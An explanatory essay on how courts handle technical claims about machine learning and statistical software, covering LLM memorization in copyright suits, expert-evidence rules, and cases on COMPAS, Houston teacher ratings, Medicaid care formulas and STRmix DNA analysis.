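# How courts have handled technical claims about machine learning

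## How a technical claim about machine learning reaches a judge

In machine learning, software gets its behaviour from data instead of from a programmer's rules. Over the past decade, judges have had to settle factual disputes about such systems and related statistical software, such as whether a risk score is reliable enough to use at sentencing, whether a program can find one person's DNA in a mixture, and whether a chatbot's model stores the books it was trained on. A large share of these disputes now concern copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending suits over generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

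Few judges are engineers, and they do not normally test a machine learning system themselves. Procedural rules determine when and in what form they receive a claim about it. Nobody can check the claim "This model contains my book" by opening the model's file and looking, because of how developers build models. The claim is useful to follow through a lawsuit because it sounds as if one could check it that way.

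### Training, weights and outputs

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. It starts as a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, have more or less random values. The training software feeds it a stretch of text and hides the next token. The formula produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Training consists of repeating this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually add further rounds on sample conversations and rated answers, which turn the text predictor into an assistant. The result is a file of numbers, about 70 billion of them for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

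Many image models work on a similar principle. The training software adds random noise to a captioned picture and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the noise well. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step, guided by the user's words.

To write text, the system runs the user's prompt through the weights, gets probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can give different answers. Small uncertainties add up over a long passage, so a model may be able to reproduce a page but hardly ever do it. If every correct token in a fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the exact passage about six times in ten. If the probability is 0.9, it does so about once in two hundred tries.

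The file of weights has no index, and no part of it corresponds to a page of a novel. Whatever the model retains of a book is spread over a great many weights that it also uses for everything else, so the developer can see every number but cannot look up a title. Developers who kept their training data can search it to learn whether the model trained on the book, but checking whether the model still retains the book requires running the model and examining its output.

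The author is alleging what researchers call memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, define it for lawyers: a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Extraction means getting that copy out of the model on purpose. Regurgitation means the model outputs memorized text, whether or not the user sought it.

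Some defenders of the developers reply that a model holds only statistical patterns and that any copying happens when a user writes a contrived prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one might as well sue toothpick makers, since a precise enough measurement of a toothpick, converted into binary and then into English, yields any newspaper article. But the person measuring the toothpick supplies all the information, while a user can extract a memorized text without supplying all of it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that memorization varies by model and by book, and that most models had not memorized most books. However, they extracted almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B using only the book's first few words as a prompt, so the rest of the text must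 have come from the model's weights.

A good deal of money depends on whether a court describes a model's weights as containing a copy of a book. According to Lemley and Cooper, if the weights contain a copy in the legal sense, then making the model is an act of copying, and so is downloading it to a company server, even if nobody ever asks for the book. The developer may still have a defence. If the weights hold only information from which the system assembles a copy on request, the output may infringe but the model probably does not.

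Chatbot users interact with a system that adds guardrails to a model, which are filters or trained behaviour meant to stop certain outputs. A chatbot that refuses to recite a novel may therefore run on a model that has memorized it. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the path from training data to output into eight stages, with choices by companies or users along the way. Much confusion in court comes from using evidence about one stage to support a claim about another.

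### The complaint, discovery and the experts

Suppose a novelist sues a developer for copyright infringement in a US federal court, alleging that the developer copied the novel for training and that the model contains it. The developer will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge must treat the alleged facts as true if they are plausible, including the allegation that the model contains the novel, and decides only whether those facts would give the novelist a legal claim.

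Courts do not treat bare conclusions this generously, so plaintiffs include examples in their complaints. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it alleged that ChatGPT, prompted with the start of an article, would continue with hundreds of words of the original, nearly unchanged. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had misused the product to get those results. A judge cannot settle that dispute from the complaint alone, so a ruling that lets a suit go forward is not a finding about the model. But a judge can dismiss a theory that fails even if the plaintiff's alleged facts are true. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), which Lemley and Cooper cite, the court dismissed the claim that every output of a model trained on the plaintiffs' books is an infringing derivative work, meaning an unlicensed adaptation.

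The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. It matters more here than in many suits because the developer holds nearly all the evidence: the training data, the weights (unless it has released them), the logs of users' conversations and the results of internal tests. The judge decides what the developer must produce and under what protections, weighing the likely value of the evidence against cost, privacy and trade secrets. These rulings limit what anyone can prove later. For example, an expert who has access only to the public chatbot can test only what its guardrails let through.

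Each side then hires and pays its own experts, who set out their opinions, data and methods in written reports and answer the other side's questions under oath. US judges can also appoint an expert but seldom do. The novelist's computer scientist reports the passages that the model produced, and the developer's expert reports how rarely ordinary users would see them. This arrangement rewards confidence: in Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), Daniel Capra, a law professor and reporter to the committee on the federal evidence rules, cites a survey in which 84 percent of lawyers said how adamantly an expert would support their side was important in choosing whom to hire.

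### The reliability ruling

Either side can object that the other's expert is not reliable enough for a jury to hear. The judge then has to examine the scientific method behind the expert's testimony.

For most of the twentieth century, judges could leave the reliability of scientific evidence to scientists. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded polygraph evidence because the technique lacked "general acceptance" in its field, and courts across the country adopted the test. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a judge applying it could essentially count heads among scientists in the field. The Supreme Court changed this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. The Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs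 expert testimony, makes the trial judge responsible for deciding whether the testimony is reliable. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, complained that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

The Court offered five factors. Applied to an expert who says that a model has memorized a novel, they would run roughly like this:

1. **Testing:** whether anyone can test the method or has done so. A second expert with the same weights, prompts and settings can rerun an extraction.
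2. **Peer review and publication:** whether other specialists have had the chance to find its flaws.
3. **Known or potential error rate:** for instance, how often the procedure reports a match for a text that the model never trained on.
4. **Standards and controls:** for instance, a rule, fixed in advance, on how long and how exact a match must be before it counts.
5. **General acceptance:** the old *Frye* test, now one consideration among several.

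No factor is decisive, and judges may add others. The appeals court gave weight, when the *Daubert* case returned to it, to whether the experts' opinions grew out of research done independently of the litigation. Memorization research does well on this factor because it began years before the copyright suits, although Lemley, who now publishes on it, discloses having represented defendants in several of them.

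Two later Supreme Court cases added to the test. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals, based partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer. The Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony because the gap between the data and the opinion was too wide. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's screening duty to cover testimony from experts who are not scientists, so a software engineer who testifies from experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion.

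The current text of Rule 702 took effect on 1 December 2023. The side offering an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help decide the case, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of them. Little of this was new in substance, but many courts had been leaving weak data and misapplied methods for the jury to weigh. The committee notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) call those rulings incorrect. The amendment also requires the opinion itself to stay within what the method can support. Capra had drafted an outright ban on overstating conclusions, but settled for a milder phrase after opposition from the Justice Department and from committee members who feared endless quarrels over wording. Under that phrase, an expert who has extracted three pages of a novel from a model may say so,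 but may not tell a jury on that basis that the model holds the whole book. Appeals courts have begun to enforce the amendment. IADC, an association of defence lawyers and so an interested party, lists 2025 decisions from three federal circuits among its strongest support.

The judge still may not choose between two reliable experts. Under the committee notes, reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so both sides' experts can meet it while contradicting each other. If nobody objects, the judge does not have to make any finding on reliability.

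New York is among the states that still use *Frye* in their own courts (Aguiar and DiLeo, *An Analysis of the Frye Standard*). Maryland switched to *Daubert* in 2020, joining the large majority of states (Crowell & Moring, *Maryland Joins "Supermajority" of States Adopting Daubert Standard*). The difference matters mainly in state criminal trials, where software evidence often appears. Under *Frye*, a court can exclude a well-tested method because it is too new to be generally accepted, and can admit an old one that its practitioners all accept, even if nobody has measured its error rate.

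### Summary judgment, trial and appeal

Once the evidence is in, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge may grant it only when no material fact is in genuine dispute, and must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it. The judge may not weigh one credible expert against another. If the novelist's expert extracted a chapter, the developer's expert says the test was faulty, and the outcome depends on who is right, the case should go to trial. Often, though, the parties agree on the facts or don't contest them, so the judge has only the law to decide, or the judge has excluded an expert and one side has no evidence left on the point. In *Daubert* itself, the families lost without a trial because their experts could not testify.

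At trial, the jury decides which version of the facts is more probable, and the judge instructs it on the law. Juries generally give no reasons, so a verdict for the novelist might leave no public account of what the jury believed about the weights. If the parties do without a jury, the judge finds the facts and must explain those findings in writing.

An appeals court hears no witnesses. It decides questions of law for itself, but it overturns a trial judge's finding of fact only for clear error and defers even more to a jury's verdict. The National Academies describe two steps for reviewing a ruling on expert testimony. The appeals court first decides for itself whether the trial judge used the right legal framework, then defers to the decision to admit or exclude the testimony unless it was an abuse of discretion. A technical finding can therefore survive an appeal without any appeals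 judge agreeing with it.

### Fair use and the facts it needs

The novelist can prove copying and still lose, because US law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use. The statute lists four factors that courts weigh together. CALI's *Chapter 12*, from an open copyright textbook, reprints them.

| Factor | Does it depend on technical facts? |
|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial | Partly: what training does with the text, and what the finished system is for |
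| Nature of the copyrighted work | Hardly: a judge can tell a novel from a manual by reading it |
| Amount and substantiality of the portion used | Yes: how much the developer copied, whether training needed whole works, how much reaches users |
| Effect on the market for the work or its value | Yes: how often outputs reproduce the work or replace it, and whether guardrails work; economic evidence matters as well |

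The fourth fair use factor now also includes the market dilution argument, that AI outputs can harm a work's market by flooding it with competing material even when they copy nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that whether a use is fair is ultimately a legal question for judges, though juries can decide disputed underlying facts.

A legal ruling can also make expert evidence irrelevant. In the first two decisions on fair use in generative AI training, both sides filed economists' reports on whether a market for training licences exists or could exist. Neither judge relied on the reports, according to *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* in Communications of the ACM. Both held that authors had no right to control that market.

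### England and Germany

English courts also hear experts whom the parties choose and pay, but an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the client. A party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence. Judges can direct opposing experts to meet and list the points they agree on, or order the parties to share a single expert. In a copyright trial, a judge decides the case without a jury and publishes the findings of fact and the reasons for them, so a reader can see which technical account the judge accepted and why.

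In Germany, technical claims reach the judge mostly through written pleadings. Each side must state its facts in detail and name its evidence, and the court treats any fact the opponent does not specifically dispute as admitted. Germany has nothing as broad as US discovery, although a party that alone has the relevant knowledge may have to answer in more detail. If a disputed technical fact matters and the judges lack the expertise to decide it, they appoint an expert who reports to them. A report commissioned by a party counts only as part of that party's argument. A German court can therefore rule on what a model contains without hearing any expert, if neither side disputes the decisive facts.

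## Secret scores used by governments: State v. Loomis and the Houston teachers' case

American judges were ruling on formulas that public agencies used to make decisions about people years before anyone sued over a chatbot. The people affected mostly relied on the constitutional right to due process, which entitles people to a fair procedure before the government takes away their liberty or property. They argued that a procedure cannot be fair if nobody outside the vendor or the agency can check the score.

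The formulas were far simpler than a language model. The sentencing tool COMPAS and Idaho's tool for setting care budgets added up weighted answers, with weights fitted to past records, so they count as machine learning only in a loose sense. Houston's teacher ratings came from a statistical model of test scores, and Arkansas sorted people into categories by fixed rules. An expert with the code and the data could have checked any of them, but both were hard to get.

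### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached.

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections departments. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the software uses information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his number of prior arrests (12). The software relies mostly on facts of this kind, and to some extent on others such as substance abuse. It produces scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Each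 score ranks the defendant within a comparison group and is not the probability that the defendant will reoffend.

Loomis scored high on all three. The report cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and called him "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

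Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not show the score was wrong without knowing how the company had calculated it. The court answered that he had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 answers. Checking the answers can reveal mistakes in the inputs, but not a wrong weight, a bug or a badly chosen comparison group. Loomis's expert had testified that judges did not know which state's population the software was comparing him with.

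Loomis also objected to COMPAS's use of gender, but secrecy kept the court from learning how the tool used it. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court did not resolve this, but ruled that using gender made the scores more accurate.

Loomis also said that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test. The court did not consider the point, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. It cited studies on both sides. California researchers had advised against the tool in 2007, while a 2010 study there found it reliable, although the tool's violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own. The justices said they were in no position to judge the science. Justice Abrahamson, concurring, called the court's lack of understanding a "significant problem" and recalled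 that neither side's lawyer had many answers at oral argument. The court had nevertheless turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

The court let the sentence stand. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, for instance when they ask whether an offender could live safely under supervision, but the score may not decide that question. They may not use it to choose between prison and probation or to set the length of a sentence, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence they impose. Any report containing a score must carry written cautions:

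- Northpointe has kept the weighting secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and cannot single out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The comparison group is national, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

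The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

### The dispute over error rates

The caution about minority offenders drew on an analysis that the news organisation ProPublica had published two months before the ruling. Its reporters matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white ones as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white ones as low risk.

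Northpointe replied that the right comparison was how often people with a given score reoffend, rather than these percentages, because a judge sees the score and does not know who will reoffend. Those rates were similar across races. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups when the same score carries the same risk of reoffending in each group.

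Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose a tool labels 300 people in each of two groups. In group A, 50 percent later reoffend, compared with 40 percent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 150 of 300 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Labelled high risk who reoffend | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk who reoffend | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
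| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

People with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so the vendor could call the tool calibrated. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to be labeled high-risk. This happens because group A has more reoffenders, so the tool labels more of its members high-risk, and 40 percent of the people who get that label would not reoffend.

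The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova put the relation into a formula during the dispute. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk. Then:

share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

For group A this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.8, or 53 percent. If *v* is the same in both groups but *p* differs, the tool cannot equalise both kinds of error unless it predicts perfectly. In Broward County, *p* was about 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

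More data would not settle which measure a court should care about. ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended, and Northpointe's to a judge who wants to know what a score means. Calibration also cannot reveal bias in the records, which show new charges rather than new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the tool's scores will reflect that difference in policing as if it were a difference in risk.

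### Whether the warnings can work

The court expected its cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves, but it is hard to see how they would. The caution about minority offenders contains no figures, and a judge who lowered a Black defendant's score to compensate would be making race a factor in the sentence, which due process forbids. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubted that the warnings would make judges sceptical, partly because they do not indicate how strong the criticisms are.

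Loomis's own sentencing suggests that the rule against decisive scores is hard to enforce. The judge had a written caution against using the scores to decide on prison, yet he cited them when he ruled out probation. He later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given them little or no weight. That may be right, but the rule depends on judges' accounts of their own reasoning, and judges may not know when a score has influenced them. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least have given an appeals court something to review.

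Each side emphasized the part of the ruling that suited it. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the warning labels. The vendor, by then renamed equivant, announced in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS.

### Houston's teacher ratings

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas was much more receptive to the demand to test a score. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS. According to the opinion, SAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and sorted the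 ratio into five bands with boundaries at −2, −1, 1 and 2.

If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about one in six teachers with exactly average results would score below −1 by luck alone, and about one in forty-four below −2. The teachers' expert, Jesse Rothstein, pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 mean practically the same thing but fall in different bands. The district defined teachers at −2 or below as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of them.

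Rothstein could not reproduce the scores, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher did. He still lacked SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. Teachers had even less information, since each score depends on the results of other teachers' students across the state. The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores, and it did not audit the scores itself. It had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

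Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method from the question of whether the score measured good teaching. The teachers' procedural due process claim survived summary judgment on the first question. Smith relied on a 1982 appeals court decision that overturned the dismissals of two air traffic controllers over drug tests, because a laboratory had destroyed their urine samples and they could not have them retested. He reasoned that Houston's teachers were equally unable to test the evidence against them, so while SAS could keep its trade secrets, the district could not fire teachers based on scores they could not check.

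The teachers argued that EVAAS scores were biased, unstable and out of line with other measures of teaching, but they lost this claim. Substantive due process, which concerns what a government does rather than how it does it, requires only a rational connection between a policy and a legitimate aim. Rothstein had conceded that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools". He also rejected a claim that the system was too vague, since teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. Finally, he rejected an equal protection claim over alleged pressure on supervisors to match their classroom ratings to EVAAS.

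Smith never found that any particular score was wrong, and the case did not reach trial. In October 2017 the district settled and agreed not to terminate teachers over value-added scores they cannot independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so it does not bind other courts.

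In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court found it enough that a defendant could check the inputs, while Smith required a way to check the calculation. Defendants in cases such as *State v. Pickett* have made the same demand about DNA software. Loomis's score was only one factor among several, which could reconcile the two rulings. Houston said the same about its scores, but Smith didn't believe it, because the district had set targets for removing teachers with low scores.

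### Idaho's care budgets

A lawsuit in Idaho led to scrutiny of the data behind the formula that the state's Medicaid programme uses to set yearly home-care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor records each person's needs, and software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho gave the example of a woman whose budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

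When many budgets fell in 2011, the state withheld the formula as a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho sued, and the errors emerged in discovery when the department's research analyst testified about how it had built the tool. The department had started with 3,512 records. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and 643 others had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records.

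Judge Lynn Winmill put the unused share at 66 percent of the original sample, but using 733 of 3,512 records leaves 79 percent unused. His figure roughly matches the unused share of the 2,200 or so records that remained after the first discard. The error doesn't affect his conclusion. The state argued that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample, but a sample of any size can be biased if the missing records differ from the rest, and the analyst had found one region substantially underrepresented.

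Winmill also noted that when staff had reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62 percent of them. Those budgets were not a representative sample, because people who ask for reconsideration are more likely to have a budget that is too low. The state's own estimate that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little was more damaging, and nobody had ever checked the actual number.

Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. This went further than the Houston ruling, which concerned only whether teachers could check their scores. The department had also kept a copyrighted assessment booklet out of appeal hearings, although it used the booklet's scores to calculate the budget. Winmill ordered the department to let participants use the relevant parts and suggested a protective order to limit who else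 could see them, an approach that might have worked for COMPAS.

Fixing the tool has been slow. The department had stopped testing it during the lawsuit, on legal advice. Winmill ordered the department to work out improvements and regular tests with the plaintiffs, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho gave preliminary approval to a settlement in October 2016. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court appointed a special master (an outside official who helps it handle a case) in 2024 to speed up the process.

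### Arkansas's home care hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed. That year the state switched to software that used a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, worth between 6 and 81 hours a week. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal court. During questioning, Brant Fries, one of the system's designers, worked out a plaintiff's category from her assessment and got a different answer from the state's. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software was using the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that left out diabetes, and had also miscoded cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that the two problems together cut the hours of hundreds of people. The vendor accepted that the cerebral palsy coding was a mistake.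 It is less clear whether the diabetes omission was also a mistake, because New York used the same version and Fries declined to call it an error, although he calculated that it had hurt about 19 percent of beneficiaries.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a separate state case, seven people whose hours had fallen by 43 percent on average argued that the department had never properly announced the change. Its official notice did not mention the new method, and a letter had told beneficiaries their services would stay the same. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven because they were likely to win their claim of inadequate notice. The coding errors played no part in the decision, and the court did not rule on whether the software allocated hours correctly.

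When a court rejects an algorithm only because the agency gave inadequate notice, the agency can adopt the same algorithm again after giving proper notice. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the method until it had adopted a proper rule, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The department issued an emergency rule and kept using the method. The federal Medicaid agency had meanwhile refused to let the department return to relying on nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that order in 2019.

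The plaintiffs' lawyer recounts in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the legislature eventually told the department to drop the system. Its replacement, which also used algorithms, classified 30 percent of people in the programme as ineligible for any care, and many of them lost their care before they could appeal.

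## DNA-mixture software: United States v. Gissantaner and State v. Pickett

Unlike the use of COMPAS at Eric Loomis's sentencing, prosecutors' use of a program's output at a criminal trial must meet the rules of evidence. Courts have held dozens of hearings on programs that look for a particular person's DNA in a sample that several people left. These programs fit a statistical model afresh to each sample, rather than learning from a huge body of data as a language model does. The leading vendors treat their code as proprietary, so defendants have asked for much the same access that Houston's teachers wanted.

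### Why mixtures need software

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at about two dozen places on the genome, called loci, where a short sequence repeats and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele, and everyone inherits two at each locus, one from each parent. If a bloodstain comes from one person, the laboratory's chart shows one or two peaks at each locus, and an analyst can compare them with a suspect's alleles by eye.

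A gun that several people have touched produces a messier chart. Five alleles at one locus could come from three people (two, two and one) or from four (two, one, one and one). Peak heights give some idea of how much DNA each person left, but when people share an allele, their peaks add together. The copying process also creates small false peaks, known as stutter, next to the real ones. If someone left only a few cells, some of their alleles may not show up, so a missing allele no longer rules a suspect out. Analysts used to resolve these ambiguities by judgment, and studies suggest that knowing the other evidence in a case influences that judgment, often against the suspect.

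Probabilistic genotyping replaces much of this judgment with calculation. The analyst still has to estimate how many people contributed. The program then selects a set of alleles for each contributor, calculates how well the selection explains the peaks, changes it slightly and repeats, favouring changes that improve the fit. John Buckleton, who co-developed STRmix, a leading program, compared this to the children's game in which a parent calls out "hotter" or "colder". The program produces a weighted list of possible allele pairs for each contributor. The search is partly random, so no two runs give exactly the same result.

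The program then compares the list with the suspect's DNA profile. Suppose that at one locus it gives 80 percent of the weight to pair A and 20 percent to pair B, that the suspect has pair A, and that 5 percent of the population has pair A and 10 percent has pair B. The evidence scores 0.8 if the suspect is the contributor and 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.06 if a random stranger is. Dividing 0.8 by 0.06 gives a likelihood ratio of about 13, which means that the peaks are about 13 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if a stranger did. The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci, so seven loci like this one would give about 75 million. Real programs add corrections, but this is how they can get such large numbers from a few cells.

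### Eight or nine cells on a pistol

In September 2015, during a quarrel over a shared driveway in Michigan, a neighbour told a 911 dispatcher that Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon, had a gun. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *United States of America v. Daniel Gissantaner* (2019), police found a pistol in a locked chest belonging to Cory Patton, another felon who lived in the house and had the only key. Patton said both that he had taken the gun from Gissantaner and that he had found it on the kitchen counter. Gissantaner faced at least 15 years in prison for possessing it, and the case rested mainly on DNA.

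The state police laboratory concluded that three people had left DNA on the pistol. STRmix attributed 68 percent of it to one person, 25 percent to another and 7 percent to a third. The third share came to about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), the amount of DNA in eight or nine cells. The laboratory reported that the results were at least 49 million times more likely if the DNA came from Gissantaner and two unknown people than if it came from three unknown people.

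That figure compares how well two hypotheses explain the DNA. To learn how probable it is that Gissantaner was a contributor, one also needs the odds before the test, which depend on the other evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If the odds before the test were one to a million, multiplying by 49 million gives 49 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent. This is strong evidence, but much weaker than "49 million to one that he is guilty". If the odds before the test were one to a billion, they would be about 0.05 to 1 afterwards, and Gissantaner would probably not be the source. His actual odds before the test were far higher than either of these, since he lived in the house and Patton had linked him to the gun.

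The answer also depends on the ratio. One expert noted testimony that it might be as low as 5 million, which would reduce the odds in the example from 49:1 to 5:1. Another pointed out that the laboratory had reported a cautious figure, about a tenth of the program's central estimate. Even if the DNA was certainly Gissantaner's, he might not have held the gun, because a handshake with Patton could have transferred a few cells.

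Judges have also treated the likelihood ratio as the odds that the suspect is the source, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In *Gissantaner*, Judge Janet Neff explained the fallacy in her opinion but still summarised the laboratory's conclusion as "49 million times more likely to be Defendant than some unknown contributor". The New Jersey Appellate Division made the same mistake in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) when it defined the ratio as comparing the probability that one person contributed with the probability that someone else did.

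### The Daubert factors in two courts

After a two-day hearing in 2018, Neff still found the evidence too unclear to rule on. She asked both sides to suggest experts, then used her power as a federal judge to appoint two. Michael Coble, a forensic geneticist, concluded that the laboratory had used STRmix properly. Dan Krane, a biologist, accepted the general method but thought this sample fell outside the range in which the laboratory had tested the software. Neff excluded the evidence in October 2019. The government appealed, and the Sixth Circuit reversed her in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Sutton.

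On testing, Neff asked whether anyone besides the developers had adequately tested the program on samples like this one. The laboratory's summary of its own tests did not cover a contribution this small. Prosecutors then supplied tables showing that the laboratory had run comparable samples, but the tables left out the likelihood ratios and the rates of false positives and false negatives. Neff counted the testing factor strongly against the evidence. Sutton thought the factor instead concerned whether scientists can test the method, which they can do by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the program identifies them. Whether they have tested it well enough, he thought, is usually a matter for cross-examination. He added that the laboratory had tested contributions as small as 3.2 percent and as light as 10 picograms, and that Neff had turned down an offer of more data.

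Sutton's version of the factor is easy to satisfy because almost any program can be tested in this sense. Krane objected more specifically that an analyst needs to know when to stop trusting the results, and that a list of samples without error rates does not provide this information.

By June 2019 there were 53 peer-reviewed articles on STRmix or related topics. The developers had co-written most of them, so Neff gave peer review only some weight, and none for low-level mixtures. Sutton held that anonymous review by other scientists is enough, even if the developers wrote the article. He also noted that Buckleton is a New Zealand civil servant and that the revenue from STRmix goes to a government institute.

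On error rates, Sutton cited a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1 percent of them, and most of the false inclusions had low likelihood ratios. Coble offered a rule of thumb from the mathematician Alan Turing, that the chance of error is about one divided by the ratio. The rule has a good mathematical basis if the program's statistical model is correct, because the average ratio among people who did not contribute is then exactly 1, so at most one in 49 million of them can have a ratio of 49 million or more. But a study of 300,000 people cannot confirm an error rate that small, so the figure depends on the model being correct, which is harder to be sure of when the sample contains only a few cells.

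The judges also disagreed about standards, which *Daubert* treats alongside error rates. An FBI-sponsored working group had published guidelines for validating these programs, but Neff objected that no binding standards existed. Sutton was satisfied that the laboratory had followed the guidelines and passed an FBI audit.

On general acceptance, Neff found that scientists accepted STRmix for simpler mixtures but still disagreed about tiny, complex ones. She cited a 2016 report by the president's science advisers, who considered such programs reliable for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. The share attributed to Gissantaner was 7 percent. Sutton pointed to the more than 45 laboratories using STRmix and the many courts that had admitted its results. He quoted the advisers' praise for the software but didn't mention their 20 percent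 limit. He did, however, cite later tests, by 31 laboratories and by the FBI, that included smaller shares.

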